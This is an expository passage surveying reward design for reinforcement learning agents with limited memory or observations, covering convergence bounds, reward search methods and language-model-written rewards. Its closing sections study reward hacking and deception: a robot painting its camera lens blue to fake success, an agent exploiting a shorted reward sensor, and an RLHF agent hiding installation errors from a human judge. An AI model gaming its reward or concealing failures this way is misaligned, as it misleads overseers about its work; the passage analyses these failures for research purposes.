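Chandak and colleagues isolate the error that comes from missing memory. They split each change to the Q-table into a step towards the averaged solution, random noise and an offset. For the agent's latest action a, the offset is

E[r + γV(S′) | full history, a] − E[r + γV(S′) | S, a]

where V(S′) is the highest Q-value in the next agent state. With even exploration, the offset for running the machine is 1 when it is warm and −1 when it is cold. The offsets cancel in the long run, so the table converges. Over a shorter period they may not cancel, and Chandak and colleagues have no good bound on their combined effect without further assumptions.

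They also bound the error that remains after convergence. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the agent state predicts the next observation almost as well as the full history does, with probabilities that differ by at most ε in total variation. Then the learned Q-values differ from the optimal values for the full history by at most

ε ÷ (1 − γ)²

Since no Q-value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), the bound is informative only if ε is smaller than 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, the predictions must be accurate to within one percentage point for every possible history. Kara and Yüksel consider such worst-case conditions too restrictive for POMDPs, where the usual guarantees hold only on average.

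The bound suggests choosing f so that the agent state predicts observations well. A sufficient statistic is a summary of data that loses nothing relevant. Chandak and colleagues look for approximate sufficient statistics that an agent can update step by step. In a POMDP, the belief state is an exact sufficient statistic, but it can take infinitely many values. Chandak and colleagues prove that if the influence of the distant past fades, a long enough window of recent observations and actions can be as accurate as the designer likes.

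Chandak and colleagues also train one neural network to compute the agent state and another to predict the next observation from it. A Q-learning network uses the agent state to choose actions. They tested this agent on balancing a pole and driving a car up a hill, both with speeds hidden, and on a random walk that depended on all past positions. It learned all three tasks, while a Q-learning network that saw only the current observation learned little. The tests support using memory, but they don't show that predicting observations is the best way to choose f, because the comparison agent had no memory and the results show only one run per task. An agent that tries to predict everything may also waste memory on details that don't affect its reward.

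How long does the window have to be? Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, assume that old information fades at a steady rate. If two observers start with different beliefs and then see the same action and observation, the distance between their beliefs must shrink by at least a factor of 1 − κ. Replacing the full history with a window of l past steps then changes a policy's value by at most

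2(1 − κ)ˡ ÷ (1 − γ)²

With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, keeping the error below 0.1, or 1% of the highest possible value, requires a window of 11 past steps. Even with only two observations and two actions, there are about 8.4 million such windows. The hidden-worm world violates the assumption because walking along a corridor does not bring conflicting beliefs about the worm closer together.

### A simple agent in any environment

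Dong and colleagues also bound how quickly an agent learns. Their agent is a Q-learner that adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried in an agent state and gradually plans further ahead. They place no limit on how complex the environment is. Their measure is regret, the agent's total shortfall compared with a reference policy that earns λ per step in the long run:

Regret(T) = E[(λ − r₁) + (λ − r₂) + … + (λ − r_T)]

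The bound depends on two properties of the problem. One is the reference policy's averaging time τ: from any starting history, its average reward over T steps is within τ/T of λ. The other is the distortion Δ, the largest difference between the optimal Q-values of two histories that share an agent state, for any planning horizon of τ or longer. With S agent states and A actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, regret is at most

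(√(SA) + τ) T⁴ᐟ⁵ + SA T¹ᐟ⁵ + τ⁵ + ΔT

The number of environment states doesn't appear in the bound. If we divide the bound by T, every term except the last shrinks towards zero as T grows, so in the long run the agent loses at most 3Δ per step compared with the reference policy. It loses at most 4Δ per step compared with the best possible policy, where Δ now uses the averaging time of the best policy based on the agent state. In some environments, even that agent-state policy loses at least Δ.

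A service station example illustrates the agent. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service costs $0.50 per step, while slow service is free but often takes longer. Arrivals depend on the longest service time among the last dozen customers, but the agent state records only whether a customer is present. Always serving slowly earns about $0.09 per step, and always serving fast earns $0.50. Two simpler agents never leave slow service because small changes produce no gain they can detect. The Q-learner eventually learns that fast service brings more customers.

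The guarantee is much weaker in practice. The agent's planning horizon grows with the fifth root of time, so the agent needs ten billion steps to reach a horizon of 100. With two agent states and two actions, the first term of the full bound exceeds the largest possible loss until about 4 × 10¹⁶ steps have passed. Dong and colleagues say such bounds rarely predict real performance, and they used a faster, hand-tuned schedule for the service station. They also keep f fixed, whereas many successful agents learn it. The published version of *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* adds that the bound becomes vacuous if the averaging time is infinite, since the agent might never recover from an early mistake.

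The bound is also uninformative for the machine. With rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the distortion is 1, so the bound on the loss is 3 or 4 per step, though the loss cannot exceed 1.

### Which reward should the designer choose?

These theorems mostly leave that question open, because they take a reward as given and bound how well the agent learns to collect it. If the agent's reward differs from the designer's, low regret doesn't mean that the designer gets what they want. For example, an agent whose reward is always zero has no regret and no distortion, but it is useless to the designer.

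Reducing distortion isn't a reliable way to choose a reward either. Before rescaling, the machine's distortion is 2 with the designer's reward. It is still 2 after adding the running bonus or the history-based shaping, although either addition leads the agent to the best policy.

The convergence results are more useful for comparing rewards. A designer with a simulator can estimate r̄ and the transition frequencies for a given way of exploring, solve for the policy that Q-learning would reach with each candidate reward, and score those policies using the designer's reward. This requires a simulator close enough to the real environment, and the prediction may fail if the agent changes how it explores as it learns.

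Zaccaria and colleagues come closer to giving direct advice to a designer who wants high reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. An agent with a short memory can misjudge the cost as well as the reward, so a policy that seems to stay below the limit may exceed it. They recommend lowering the limit by the approximation error. Their algorithm subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and adjusts that multiple during learning. The designer still has to supply the original reward and cost.

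### Reward as an observation

So far, the agent has used rewards only to update its values, but a reward can also reveal the hidden state. In the machine example, a last reward of 0.2 means that the machine is now cold, while 1 or −1 means that it is warm. An agent that remembered only its last reward could therefore act optimally. This requires a reward that comes from outside the agent, such as a meter reading, because a reward that the agent computes from its own memory and observations gives it no new information.

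Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as Observation*, train agents that see only their past rewards and actions. Suppose an agent on a line gets a reward equal to minus its distance from a target. A reward of −3 means the target is three steps to the left or right. If the agent moves one step right and the reward rises to −2, the target is to the right.

The agents used a recurrent network and, during training, also learned to imitate an expert that saw normal observations. They performed 95% as well as agents that saw the full state when moving a point to a target, 66% as well when balancing a pole and 70% as well in a driving game. In the point task, their score fell from 99% of the optimum in one dimension to 57% in six, while the full-state agents stayed above 99%.

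Because these agents ignore images, they can keep working when the scenery changes. The driving agent went from a two-dimensional game to a three-dimensional version without retraining, and also steered a simulated robot through scans of two buildings. In another test, Byrd and colleagues trained one network to estimate the pole's state from images and another to estimate only the reward, using 100,000 samples for each. The agent using the estimated state scored 189, about the same as random actions, while the agent using the estimated reward scored 736.

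Byrd and colleagues also give a bound on what an agent loses by seeing only rewards:

Lε ÷ (1 − γ)

Here ε is the largest error in reconstructing the state from past rewards and actions, and L limits how quickly the optimal value changes between states. This limit on the optimal value is too weak to prove the stated bound, because two nearby states can have the same optimal value but require opposite actions. An agent that confuses them will lose reward even if L is zero. If L instead limits how quickly the Q-value of each action changes, the argument holds with a bound of 2Lε/(1 − γ). The error ε must also cover the agent's first steps, when it has few past rewards and actions from which to reconstruct the state.

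Rewards that rank policies identically can therefore differ in how much they reveal about the hidden state. A reward given only at the goal reveals almost nothing along the way, and Byrd and colleagues say that their method needs frequent, informative rewards. Potential-based shaping can provide such rewards if someone can measure the hidden state. An agent that observes its rewards can follow policies that use the extra information, but it then needs those rewards after training as well. In the building scans, the simulator computed them from the robot's exact position along a recorded route, and a real robot would have to estimate that position.

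## How is a good reward found, and what does the search cost?

The Fish-or-Bait search compared 59,319 combinations of three numbers. A reward with ten numbers and 39 possible values for each would have about eight million billion combinations, far too many to try. To choose a reward with that many numbers, a designer has to use knowledge about the agent or a search that concentrates on promising candidates.

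### Working out a bonus from theory

If a designer knows exactly what an agent's shortcut leaves out, the designer can sometimes use theory to derive a reward that makes up for it. Sorg does this for an agent that doesn't know which MDP it is in. The agent starts with a probability for each possible MDP and updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule after every step. An ideal agent would also plan for how its beliefs will change, and so account for the value of gaining information, but this is intractable because the plan has to cover every belief the agent might come to hold. Sorg's agent instead plans in the average of the possible MDPs as if its beliefs were final, so its plans give no value to learning.

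A bonus restores some of that value:

bonus(s, a) = β₁ σ_R(s, a) + β₂ √( Σₛ′ σ_T(s′ | s, a)² )

Here σ_R is the standard deviation of the expected reward across the MDPs the agent considers possible, and σ_T is the corresponding standard deviation for each transition probability. Both measure the agent's uncertainty about the world, not the world's randomness. Suppose a door either always opens or never does, and the agent considers both equally likely. The probabilities of the door opening and staying shut are then each either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The bonus for trying the door is β₂√(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71β₂, and it falls to zero after one try. If the agent knows that a door opens at random half the time, it never gets a bonus for trying that door.

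Sorg proves that a suitably weighted bonus makes the agent optimistic, with high probability: it values every state at least as highly as the state deserves. An optimistic agent either does well or discovers that it was wrong. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, its policy is within 4ε of optimal on all but about

Σ C(s, a) ÷ (ε(1 − γ)²) × ln(1/δ) × ln(1/(ε(1 − γ)))

time steps, leaving out constants. C(s, a) is the number of tries it takes to bring the bonus for that state and action below a threshold. If the agent knows that the world is deterministic, one try is enough. If it knows nothing that connects one state to another, C grows steeply with the number of states, and the bonus shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n tries. Strehl and Littman had already proposed a bonus of that form on other grounds, so Sorg's result suggests that it, too, compensates for a planning shortcut.

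The theorem also prescribes the weight β₂, but the value is too large to be useful. For five states, two actions, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, it is about 6,000, although no reward exceeds 1. In practice, Sorg took the form of the bonus from the theory and found much smaller weights by search.

In the first test, the agent moves along a chain of five states. One action advances it and gives a reward of 1 at the far end, while the other returns it to the start and gives a reward of 0.2. Each action has the other's effect one time in five. Sorg multiplied the rewards by ten, so the best policy averages a total of 3,677 over 1,000 steps. An agent that had to learn each transition separately scored 3,465 with the variance bonus, 3,462 with a 1/√n bonus and 3,078 with none. The results show that a bonus helps, but not that the variance bonus is better than the older 1/√n bonus.

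Hunt the Wumpus separates them. The agent explores a four-by-four cave that hides a monster and some pits, any of which will kill it. It smells the monster and feels a breeze from the pits only from neighbouring squares. It has one arrow, which earns 1 if it hits the monster, and every other step costs 0.01. Each agent knew the probabilities that generated the caves, but had only one life in each:

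| Agent | Average score per cave |
|---|---|
| Variance bonus | 0.508 |
| 1/n bonus | 0.293 |
| 1/√n bonus | 0.291 |
| No bonus | 0.266 |

A count-based bonus rewards any action the agent has rarely taken, even one that yields no information. With a large 1/√n bonus, the agent spent most of its time on safe actions such as turning in circles. The variance bonus uses what the agent already knows, so it rewards steps that could reveal where the monster is. Even with this bonus, the agent sometimes looked for more pits after it had located the monster. The variance bonus's advantage also depends on correct starting probabilities, which are easy to specify for an invented cave but much harder for a real one.

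### Adjusting the reward during the agent's life

Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, start from the observation that a planner turns a reward into behaviour. The numbers in the reward are therefore also parameters of the policy, and the agent can adjust them as it would adjust a policy. Their algorithm, Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), is the gradient method behind the maze and Othello results. It needs a list of features, such as the recency bonus, and it learns a weight for each. It also needs the designer's reward while the agent is acting. At every step, the agent does the following:

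1. It plans with the current weights w to get a value Q(a) for each action, and it also computes ∇Q(a), which says how much each weight contributes to that value.
2. It picks an action with a probability proportional to e^(τQ(a)), where a higher τ makes it favour the best action more strongly.
3. It takes the action and receives the designer's reward r.
4. It updates a trace of which weights made its recent actions more likely: z ← ξz + τ[∇Q(a) − Σ_b μ(b)∇Q(b)]. Here μ(b) is the probability it gave to action b, and ξ sets how fast the trace fades.
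5. It changes the weights: w ← w + α(rz − λw). Here α is the learning rate, and λ keeps the weights from growing without limit.
6. It updates whatever its reward needs to know about the past, such as when it last visited each square.

Suppose the bird is equally likely to go left or right. Its plan for going left would collect 3 units of recency bonus, and its plan for going right would collect 1, so the average is 2. If it goes left, the trace for the recency weight rises by τ(3 − 2). If it soon finds a worm, the weight increases, and the bird will favour stale places more strongly.

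Computing the gradient uses the same search tree as planning, but each node has to store one number per weight as well as a value, so the overhead is proportional to the number of weights. Sorg and colleagues prove that, if the agent's model is fixed and some technical conditions hold, the weights converge, usually to a local optimum.

If the agent plans only one step ahead, Q(a) is simply the reward, and PGRD becomes OLPOMDP, an existing method for learning a policy directly. With deeper planning and one weight for every pair of observation and action, the reward can still produce any policy, even if the agent's model is wrong. To give each action a chosen score C(o, a), the designer can set

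R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σₒ′ T(o′ | o, a) maxₐ′ C(o′, a′)

The planner then adds back exactly what the second term subtracts.

Sorg and colleagues tested this in the foraging world. When the bird could see the worm and learn a correct model, a reward table with 324 weights brought birds of every planning depth close to the optimum within 5,000 steps. A reward with four weights, two of them for recency, worked faster for birds that could plan four to six steps ahead. Birds that planned fewer steps ahead never reached the optimum with it.

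The researchers then gave the bird a model that left out the walls between the corridors. With the full table, the bird still approached the optimum, but learning took more than ten times as long, and the bird that ignored the model learned fastest. PGRD also adjusted the recency bonus for the bird with the hidden worm, and in that experiment planning helped.

PGRD improves a reward within one lifetime, but these results also relied on many other lifetimes, because Sorg and colleagues chose the learning rate and trace setting that worked best for each planning depth. A designer who could run the agent only once would have to guess both settings.

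### Does the search pay for itself?

The time an agent spends improving its reward could go into deeper planning instead. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, therefore distinguish weak mitigation, which ignores the cost of finding the reward, from strong mitigation, which requires the search to fit within the agent's own budget:

best result of an agent that also searches for a reward, at cost ≤ B
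is greater than
best result of an agent that only plans, at cost ≤ B

Weak mitigation can still be worthwhile if many agents share the reward that the search finds. If a designer builds 60,000 identical Fish-or-Bait agents, the search adds only about one extra lifetime of computation per agent.

To test the stronger claim, Bratman and colleagues split the agent into an actor, which plans with whatever reward it has, and a critic, which chooses that reward to increase the designer's reward. One critic used PGRD. Another, AtEase, chose rewards from a fixed list and kept each one for a while before judging it, because a reward's effects can take many steps to appear. In the taxi world, where the agent must pick up and deliver a passenger, the successful critic used Q-learning to choose a different reward for each situation.

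In each world, the researchers measured computing time per decision and looked for the point where plain planning caught up. These are the results when the actor received a model in advance:

| World | Reward search wins below |
|---|---|
| Small foraging grid | 0.22 ms per decision |
| Larger foraging grid with pits | 8 ms |
| Foraging grid with dark rooms | 2 ms |
| Taxi | 4 ms |

In the small grid, a conventional agent that planned 11 steps ahead was optimal, so a better reward could not improve it. When the actors had to learn their models, reward search performed best at every tested budget in the two larger foraging grids. Bratman and colleagues attribute this partly to rewards that kept the agent exploring, which improved its model. In the taxi world, however, the Q-learning critic failed when the actor was learning too, perhaps because the actor's behaviour kept changing.

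Further experiments used Othello on two board sizes, with 12 trials of 30,000 games for each agent. The critic could nearly double the time per move, but agents with a critic still played better than conventional agents that used the same amount of time.

This is good evidence that reward search can be worth the time it takes, at least when compared with agents that spend all their time on planning. Those agents couldn't use the time to learn a leaf score, which had matched the best general reward in Sorg's deepest Othello test. In the small grid, the critic also had a feature for the distance to the food, which a planner with only the designer's reward lacked. The critic still helped in the larger grids, where it did not have that feature.

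### Evolution and lucky candidates

PGRD works only if the designer can calculate how the agent's behaviour depends on its reward. An evolutionary search doesn't need that calculation. It tries a group of rewards, varies the best ones and repeats. It can search a large space more efficiently than the exhaustive Boxes search did, but it still has to run the agent with every candidate it tries.

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for values of the 12 numbers in a homeostatic reward. The reward had four artificial needs, which the agent could relieve by seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, or opening or closing something. One search method, CMA-ES, drew ten candidates at a time from a bell-shaped distribution and shifted the distribution towards the better ones. The other picked candidates at random. Each method tried 120 rewards, and each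 reward was tested with three training runs on each of two tasks. Including the final checks, this took 1,560 runs of about two million steps each, or 3.1 billion steps in all.

A reward's score was the agent's average success rate throughout training, so faster learning raised the score. The best candidate from CMA-ES scored 0.707, against 0.610 for random search. Metoyer then retested the top three from each method with ten new runs per task. All three from CMA-ES scored lower than before, while all three from random search scored higher. The best scores were now 0.596 for CMA-ES and 0.632 for random search. A final test on the same two tasks found no clear difference between the two selected rewards.

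Metoyer explains the drop as a winner's curse. The more a search concentrates on high scores from a few noisy runs, the more likely it is to pick rewards that scored well by luck. New runs can correct the score, but they require more computation. One search with each method is too little evidence to conclude that CMA-ES has no advantage in general.

### Designing for a particular learner

A teacher who already knows how to do the task can design a reward without testing thousands of candidates. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) has the teacher choose the reward that maximises a measure of how quickly it helps the agent learn. The choice is constrained so that people can understand the new reward and the best policies under it are also best under the original reward.

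In the simplest version, the teacher knows the optimal policy and its values and designs the reward once. In an adaptive version, the teacher revises the reward based on the learner's current policy, so it can stop rewarding steps the learner has mastered and concentrate on those the learner still gets wrong. A third version has no teacher, and the agent learns its own reward using an exploration bonus.

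The first property rules out rewards that teach the wrong task. Like potential-based shaping, it also rules out the reversed preference in Fish-or-Bait, so Devidze's methods suit agents that learn slowly better than agents that will never reach the best policy.

A teacher can also be wrong about the learner. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies a leader who can add a limited amount of reward to certain states to influence a follower. Its main application is computer security, where a defender sets up decoys to lure an attacker away from real targets.

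In one example, the follower can reach a goal worth 3 or a goal worth 2, and the leader can place up to 1 unit of reward on the way to the second. If the leader places the full unit, both routes are worth 3 to the follower, and the leader may gain nothing. With a budget of 1.5, the leader can raise the second route to 3.5, a margin of 0.5 over the first. Wu and colleagues look for rewards that make this margin as large as possible, so that small errors about what the follower values don't change its choice.

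They also prove a bound for a follower that chooses partly at random. The leader gets at least

1 − 2τ ln|A| ÷ (b(1 − γ))

of the payoff from a perfectly rational follower. Here τ is the follower's taste for randomness (not the τ in PGRD), |A| is the number of actions, and b is the gap between the follower's best policies and its next-best deterministic one. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the leader keeps at least 72% at τ = 0.001, but the bound guarantees nothing at τ = 0.01.

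Actual results can be much better than the bound. In a six-by-six grid, the leader would earn 0.433 with a rational follower. At τ = 0.01, the leader earned 0.429 with the robust reward and 0.335 with an ordinary optimal reward. But a reward that is robust to small errors can still earn the leader much less than knowing the follower's limits would. In a ten-by-ten grid at τ = 0.1, the leader earned only 0.001 with the robust reward and could have earned 0.194 by knowing τ.

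Wu and colleagues find the robust reward by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solving it took 10 to 20 rounds on a laptop, with each round on the smaller grid lasting up to 354 seconds. The method also needs a complete model of the follower's environment.

### Learning a reward through the learner's updates

PGRD follows the effect of a reward through a planner. Meta-gradient methods do the same for an agent that learns without planning. The agent updates its policy with the learned reward, and the designer's reward then scores the updated policy. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the general calculation. If θ holds the policy's parameters, w the reward's parameters and η the learning rate, the two steps are

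θ′ = θ + η ∇_θ J_w(θ)

dJ/dw = (∂θ′/∂w)ᵀ ∇J(θ′)

where J_w is the return under the learned reward and J is the designer's return.

Suppose an agent goes left or right with equal probability, and the designer's reward for going left is 1. The learned reward for going left is w, which is currently 0. The probability of going left is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so one policy update with step size η changes θ by ηwp(1 − p), which is 0.25ηw at p = 0.5. Each unit of θ raises p by about 0.25, so each unit of w raises the designer's return by about 0.06η. The method therefore increases w, and the next policy update makes left more likely.

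In 2018 Zheng and colleagues used this approach to learn rewards for agents that adjust their policies by gradient ascent. Devidze points out that the approach struggles when the designer's reward is very sparse. If the agent never reaches the goal, all policies score equally badly, so there is no signal for improving the learned reward. The SORS method avoids gradients through the learner by fitting a reward to a ranking of the agent's attempts, but it also needs some attempts to score higher than others.

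*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) addresses this problem with several exploration rewards that the designer supplies. Each is used to train a separate exploratory policy. The algorithm then computes how to change their shared starting policy so that the exploratory policies earn more of the designer's reward.

Methods of this kind can also learn how much weight to give a bonus someone else has written. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one such method has not been proven to preserve the optimal policies.

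### Rewards written by language models

All these searches start from features or a form of reward that a person has chosen. A language model can also propose the features, by writing the reward as a computer program. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes one such system, Eureka. Its language model reads the simulator's source code and a description of the task, then writes several reward functions. The system trains an agent with each one, and the model uses a summary of the results to write improved versions. Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

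Training runs take up most of the computation in the search. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of runs needed to find a reward for a robot that has to cross a crowd without hitting anyone. The system first applies each candidate reward to recorded journeys and checks whether it ranks success above progress and progress above collisions. This takes only minutes of ordinary computing time per generation. The system then trains small agents with the evolved rewards, has the language model revise the reward code, and saves full training for a few final rounds.

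These are the shares of journeys on which the robot reached its goal:

| Source of reward | People behave variably | People behave predictably |
|---|---|---|
| EvoNav | 93.2% | 95.6% |
| CARD, another language-model system | 91.4% | 94.3% |
| Hand-made reward (CrowdNav++) | 89.4% | 94.0% |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 92.7% |

Eureka did worse here than the hand-made reward, so its success on the 29 tasks doesn't carry over to every problem. EvoNav beat the hand-made reward by about four percentage points in the harder setting and by less than two in the easier one.

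EvoNav's first check scores a reward on how well it states the goal, not on how well an agent learns from it. It would probably discard the best Fish-or-Bait reward for a middle horizon, because that reward ranks eating worms for life above fishing for life. The later stages test learning, but only for the rewards that pass the first check. For a severely limited agent, even a few short training runs at the start might be a better filter.

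*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to search jointly for a reward and a program that turns the simulator's raw state into the agent's observations. This suits partially observable problems, where a better observation may remove the need for a complicated reward. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar evolutionary process to rewrite the learning rule.

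### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in what the designer has to provide:

| Method | What the designer needs | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Variance bonus | Probabilities for the possible worlds | Updating beliefs and planning |
| PGRD | Features, a differentiable planner and the designer's reward during the agent's life | Gradients at every step |
| Evolutionary search | A simulator, a form of reward and a way to score the agent | Several training runs per candidate |
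| Teacher's design | The optimal policy and its values | Solving the task, then an optimisation problem |
| Robust design | A full model of the follower and its environment | A mixed-integer program |
| Meta-gradients | A differentiable learner and some non-zero designer's rewards | Gradients through the learner's updates |
| Language model | A simulator, a task description and a way to score the agent | Training runs and calls to the model |

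A good simulator makes evolutionary search and language models practical, because failed candidates do no harm and many can run at once. A robot learning in the real world can rarely complete 1,560 training runs, so PGRD or meta-gradients suit it better. Both still need the designer's reward while the robot is working, so something has to measure whether the robot is succeeding.

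## What goes wrong when reward is judged from partial observations?

The sensor or person that measures a robot's success usually has an incomplete view. In the hidden-worm world, only the bird's view was limited, and the simulator still gave it the right reward whenever it ate. A program that computes the reward from the agent's latest observation has to give the same reward to any two situations that look alike, even when they deserve different rewards. A person who judges the agent can make similar mistakes and, unlike a designer who watches the hidden states, may see even less than the agent does.

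### Rewarding what the camera shows

Turner (2019), in *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, imagines a robot whose reward is a person's rating of camera images. The person is moral and intelligent, and considers each image at length before rating it. Even this ideal judge would fail, because one image can come from many situations. For example, an image of people dying could show real deaths or a perfect fake.

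In a reply, Rohin Shah gives the example of a robot that should gather all the blue blocks in one room and gets a reward for seeing blue. This may work if the robot can only move blocks, but not if it also has a brush and blue paint. Suppose the gathered blocks would fill 30% of the image and take 20 steps to collect. Finding the paint and covering the lens takes 50 steps and turns the whole image blue. If the reward at each step is the share of the image that is blue, the two plans have these returns:

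| Discount factor | Gather the blocks | Paint the lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 24.5 | 60.5 |

A robot that plans only a short way ahead does what the designer wants, but one that plans further ahead paints its lens. Turner concludes that nobody can tell from a reward alone whether it will lead to good behaviour, because that also depends on what the agent can do in its environment.

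The argument assumes that the agent is farsighted and finds the optimal policy, that it sees only part of the world, and that its reward depends only on the latest observation or the last few. Turner expects the problem to ease when observations are rich. The problem disappears when the agent sees the full state, at least in finite, deterministic environments, because some Markov reward there makes a good policy the only optimal one.

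Turner also suggests that there may be no reward on observations whose optimal policy is good. This is certainly true in some environments. If an honest policy and a dishonest one produce exactly the same observations, no reward on observations can favour the honest one, even if it depends on the whole observation history. But if the robot can't fetch the brush without seeing it, a large enough penalty for images of the brush would keep it from painting the lens. The designer has to foresee the trick, which is the harder job Turner describes, but this is sometimes possible.

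Shah's reply mentions rewards that depend on histories, and another reader proposed defining the reward on the agent's internal model of the world. With a belief state b, for example, the reward could be the expected value Σ b(x) R(x) over the hidden states x. A robot with an accurate model would predict that painting the lens moves no blocks, so it would expect no gain from painting it. Turner doubted that a designer could pick out the right things in a learned model precisely enough. A robot built to maximise diamonds would need a concept of diamonds that still matched ours after the robot had searched hard for ways to score highly. A bounded agent's model can also be wrong. The hidden-worm bird's model predicted food in empty squares, so under a reward based on that model, the bird would have received reward for worms that did not exist.

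Turner has since rejected the idea that reward functions specify goals, arguing that rewards shape what a system learns without becoming its aim. The block example still holds for a planner that maximises its reward, but it is weaker evidence about what a trained neural network will do.

### When the reward signal is wrong

A reward can also be wrong in some states because of a faulty sensor or a bug. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives each state a true reward and an observed reward, which may differ. In one example, water from the shower shorts out a household robot's reward sensor, so the robot observes the maximum reward whenever it stands there.

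If any pattern of errors is possible, the robot can't solve this problem, because it can't tell whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes. Everitt and colleagues prove that in this case every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the worst possible regret.

An agent that maximises its observed reward can do badly even when only a few states have false rewards, many states are truly good, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. In an environment with n states, it can lose 1 − 1/n per step, out of a maximum of 1. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can lose just as much, because it still has to decide which observed value best indicates a high true reward, and a state with a false reward may show that value.

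In a simulation on a grid of 25 tiles, goal tiles were worth 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. These are the averages over 100 runs of a million steps:

| Agent | Observed reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning with more random choices | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser | 0.915 | 0.765 |

The more random Q-learner was worse at maximising the observed reward but got 12 times as much true reward. The quantiliser finds the tiles with an observed reward above a threshold, picks one at random and stays there. It usually picks a real goal, but in some runs it picks the false tile and gets almost no true reward. If false states make up at most 0.1% of the total and the other assumptions hold, its long-run loss is at most about 0.06 per step. The method depends on good states being much more common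 than false ones. If one real goal and one false tile pass the threshold, it picks the false one half the time.

Data that lets the agent check a state's reward from other states can solve the problem more fully. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so nothing contradicts a false reading. Suppose there are two states, at most one of which gives false readings, and the agent observes a reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If the agent can observe both rewards from each state and gets 0 and 1 both times, those must be the true values, because any other answer would require both states to give false readings.

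Everitt and colleagues prove that the average loss per step of an agent that uses such cross-checks eventually falls to zero, provided that the agent can recover from its mistakes. The agent must also be able to learn each state's reward from either a state known to be reliable or more than 2q states, where q is the largest possible number of unreliable states. A careful human evaluation in the laboratory could provide the reliable state. Stories about human values could provide more than 2q states, because the agent can hear them in many places. Watching an expert act is less reliable, because the expert's choices mainly reveal the value of nearby states.

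This solution assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it gets the information. The robot can ask someone in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. But if that person misunderstands what the robot does in the shower, asking from another room won't help.

### A judge who sees only the log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study such a misinformed judge. They consider reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. A person compares pairs of attempts at a task, a program fits a reward to the person's choices, and the agent learns to maximise that reward. If G(s) is the true return of an attempt s, the usual model assumes that the person prefers s to s′ with probability

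1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β[G(s) − G(s′)]))

where a higher β means more consistent choices. This model assumes that the person sees everything. Lang and colleagues instead let the person see only observations o and form a belief B(s′ | o) about what happened. The attempt then appears to have the return

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′), summed over the possible attempts s′

If each state always produces the same observation, the standard method learns G_obs instead of G, even with unlimited comparisons.

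In their main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The person sees only a log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages, so a failed installation leaves the same log as no attempt. A visible failure costs 5, and a hidden one costs 5 + r because the person dislikes concealment. Suppose that r is 1 and that a person who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure:

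| After installing the driver | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installation succeeds | 11 | 11 |
| It fails and the log shows the error | −4 | −4 |
| It fails and the agent hides the error | −5 | −2 |
| The agent stops without trying | 1 | −2 |

Hiding a failure raises its apparent reward by 2, so the agent learns to suppress errors. If half the installations succeed, this policy appears to earn 4.5 on average but actually earns 3, less than the 3.5 the agent would earn by leaving errors visible. Hiding errors raises the apparent reward whenever the person's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is 83% here. A person can therefore be fairly sure that the agent is hiding something and still reward it for doing so.

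Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose an installation has only a 10% chance of success, so the best policy is to stop after the driver and earn 1. If the person is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure, stopping appears to them to earn −4.4. Trying the installation with errors visible earns −2.5 on average, and the person estimates this correctly. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything.

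Lang and colleagues define these failures using two averages over a policy's attempts: how much the person overestimates the return, E⁺, and how much the person underestimates it, E⁻. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows

- deceptive inflation if it has a higher E⁺ and a higher apparent return;
- overjustification if it has a lower E⁻ and a lower true return.

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Overjustification can be ordinary, as when a doctoral student spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

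Their theorem assumes, as before, that each state always produces the same observation. It compares a policy that looks optimal but isn't with a truly optimal policy that doesn't look optimal. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second, because a policy's apparent return minus its true return is E⁺ − E⁻. The policy that only looks optimal has a higher apparent return and a lower true one, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. That requires a higher E⁺, which meets the remaining condition for deceptive inflation, or a lower E⁻, which meets the remaining condition for overjustification.

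### What can a model of the judge recover?

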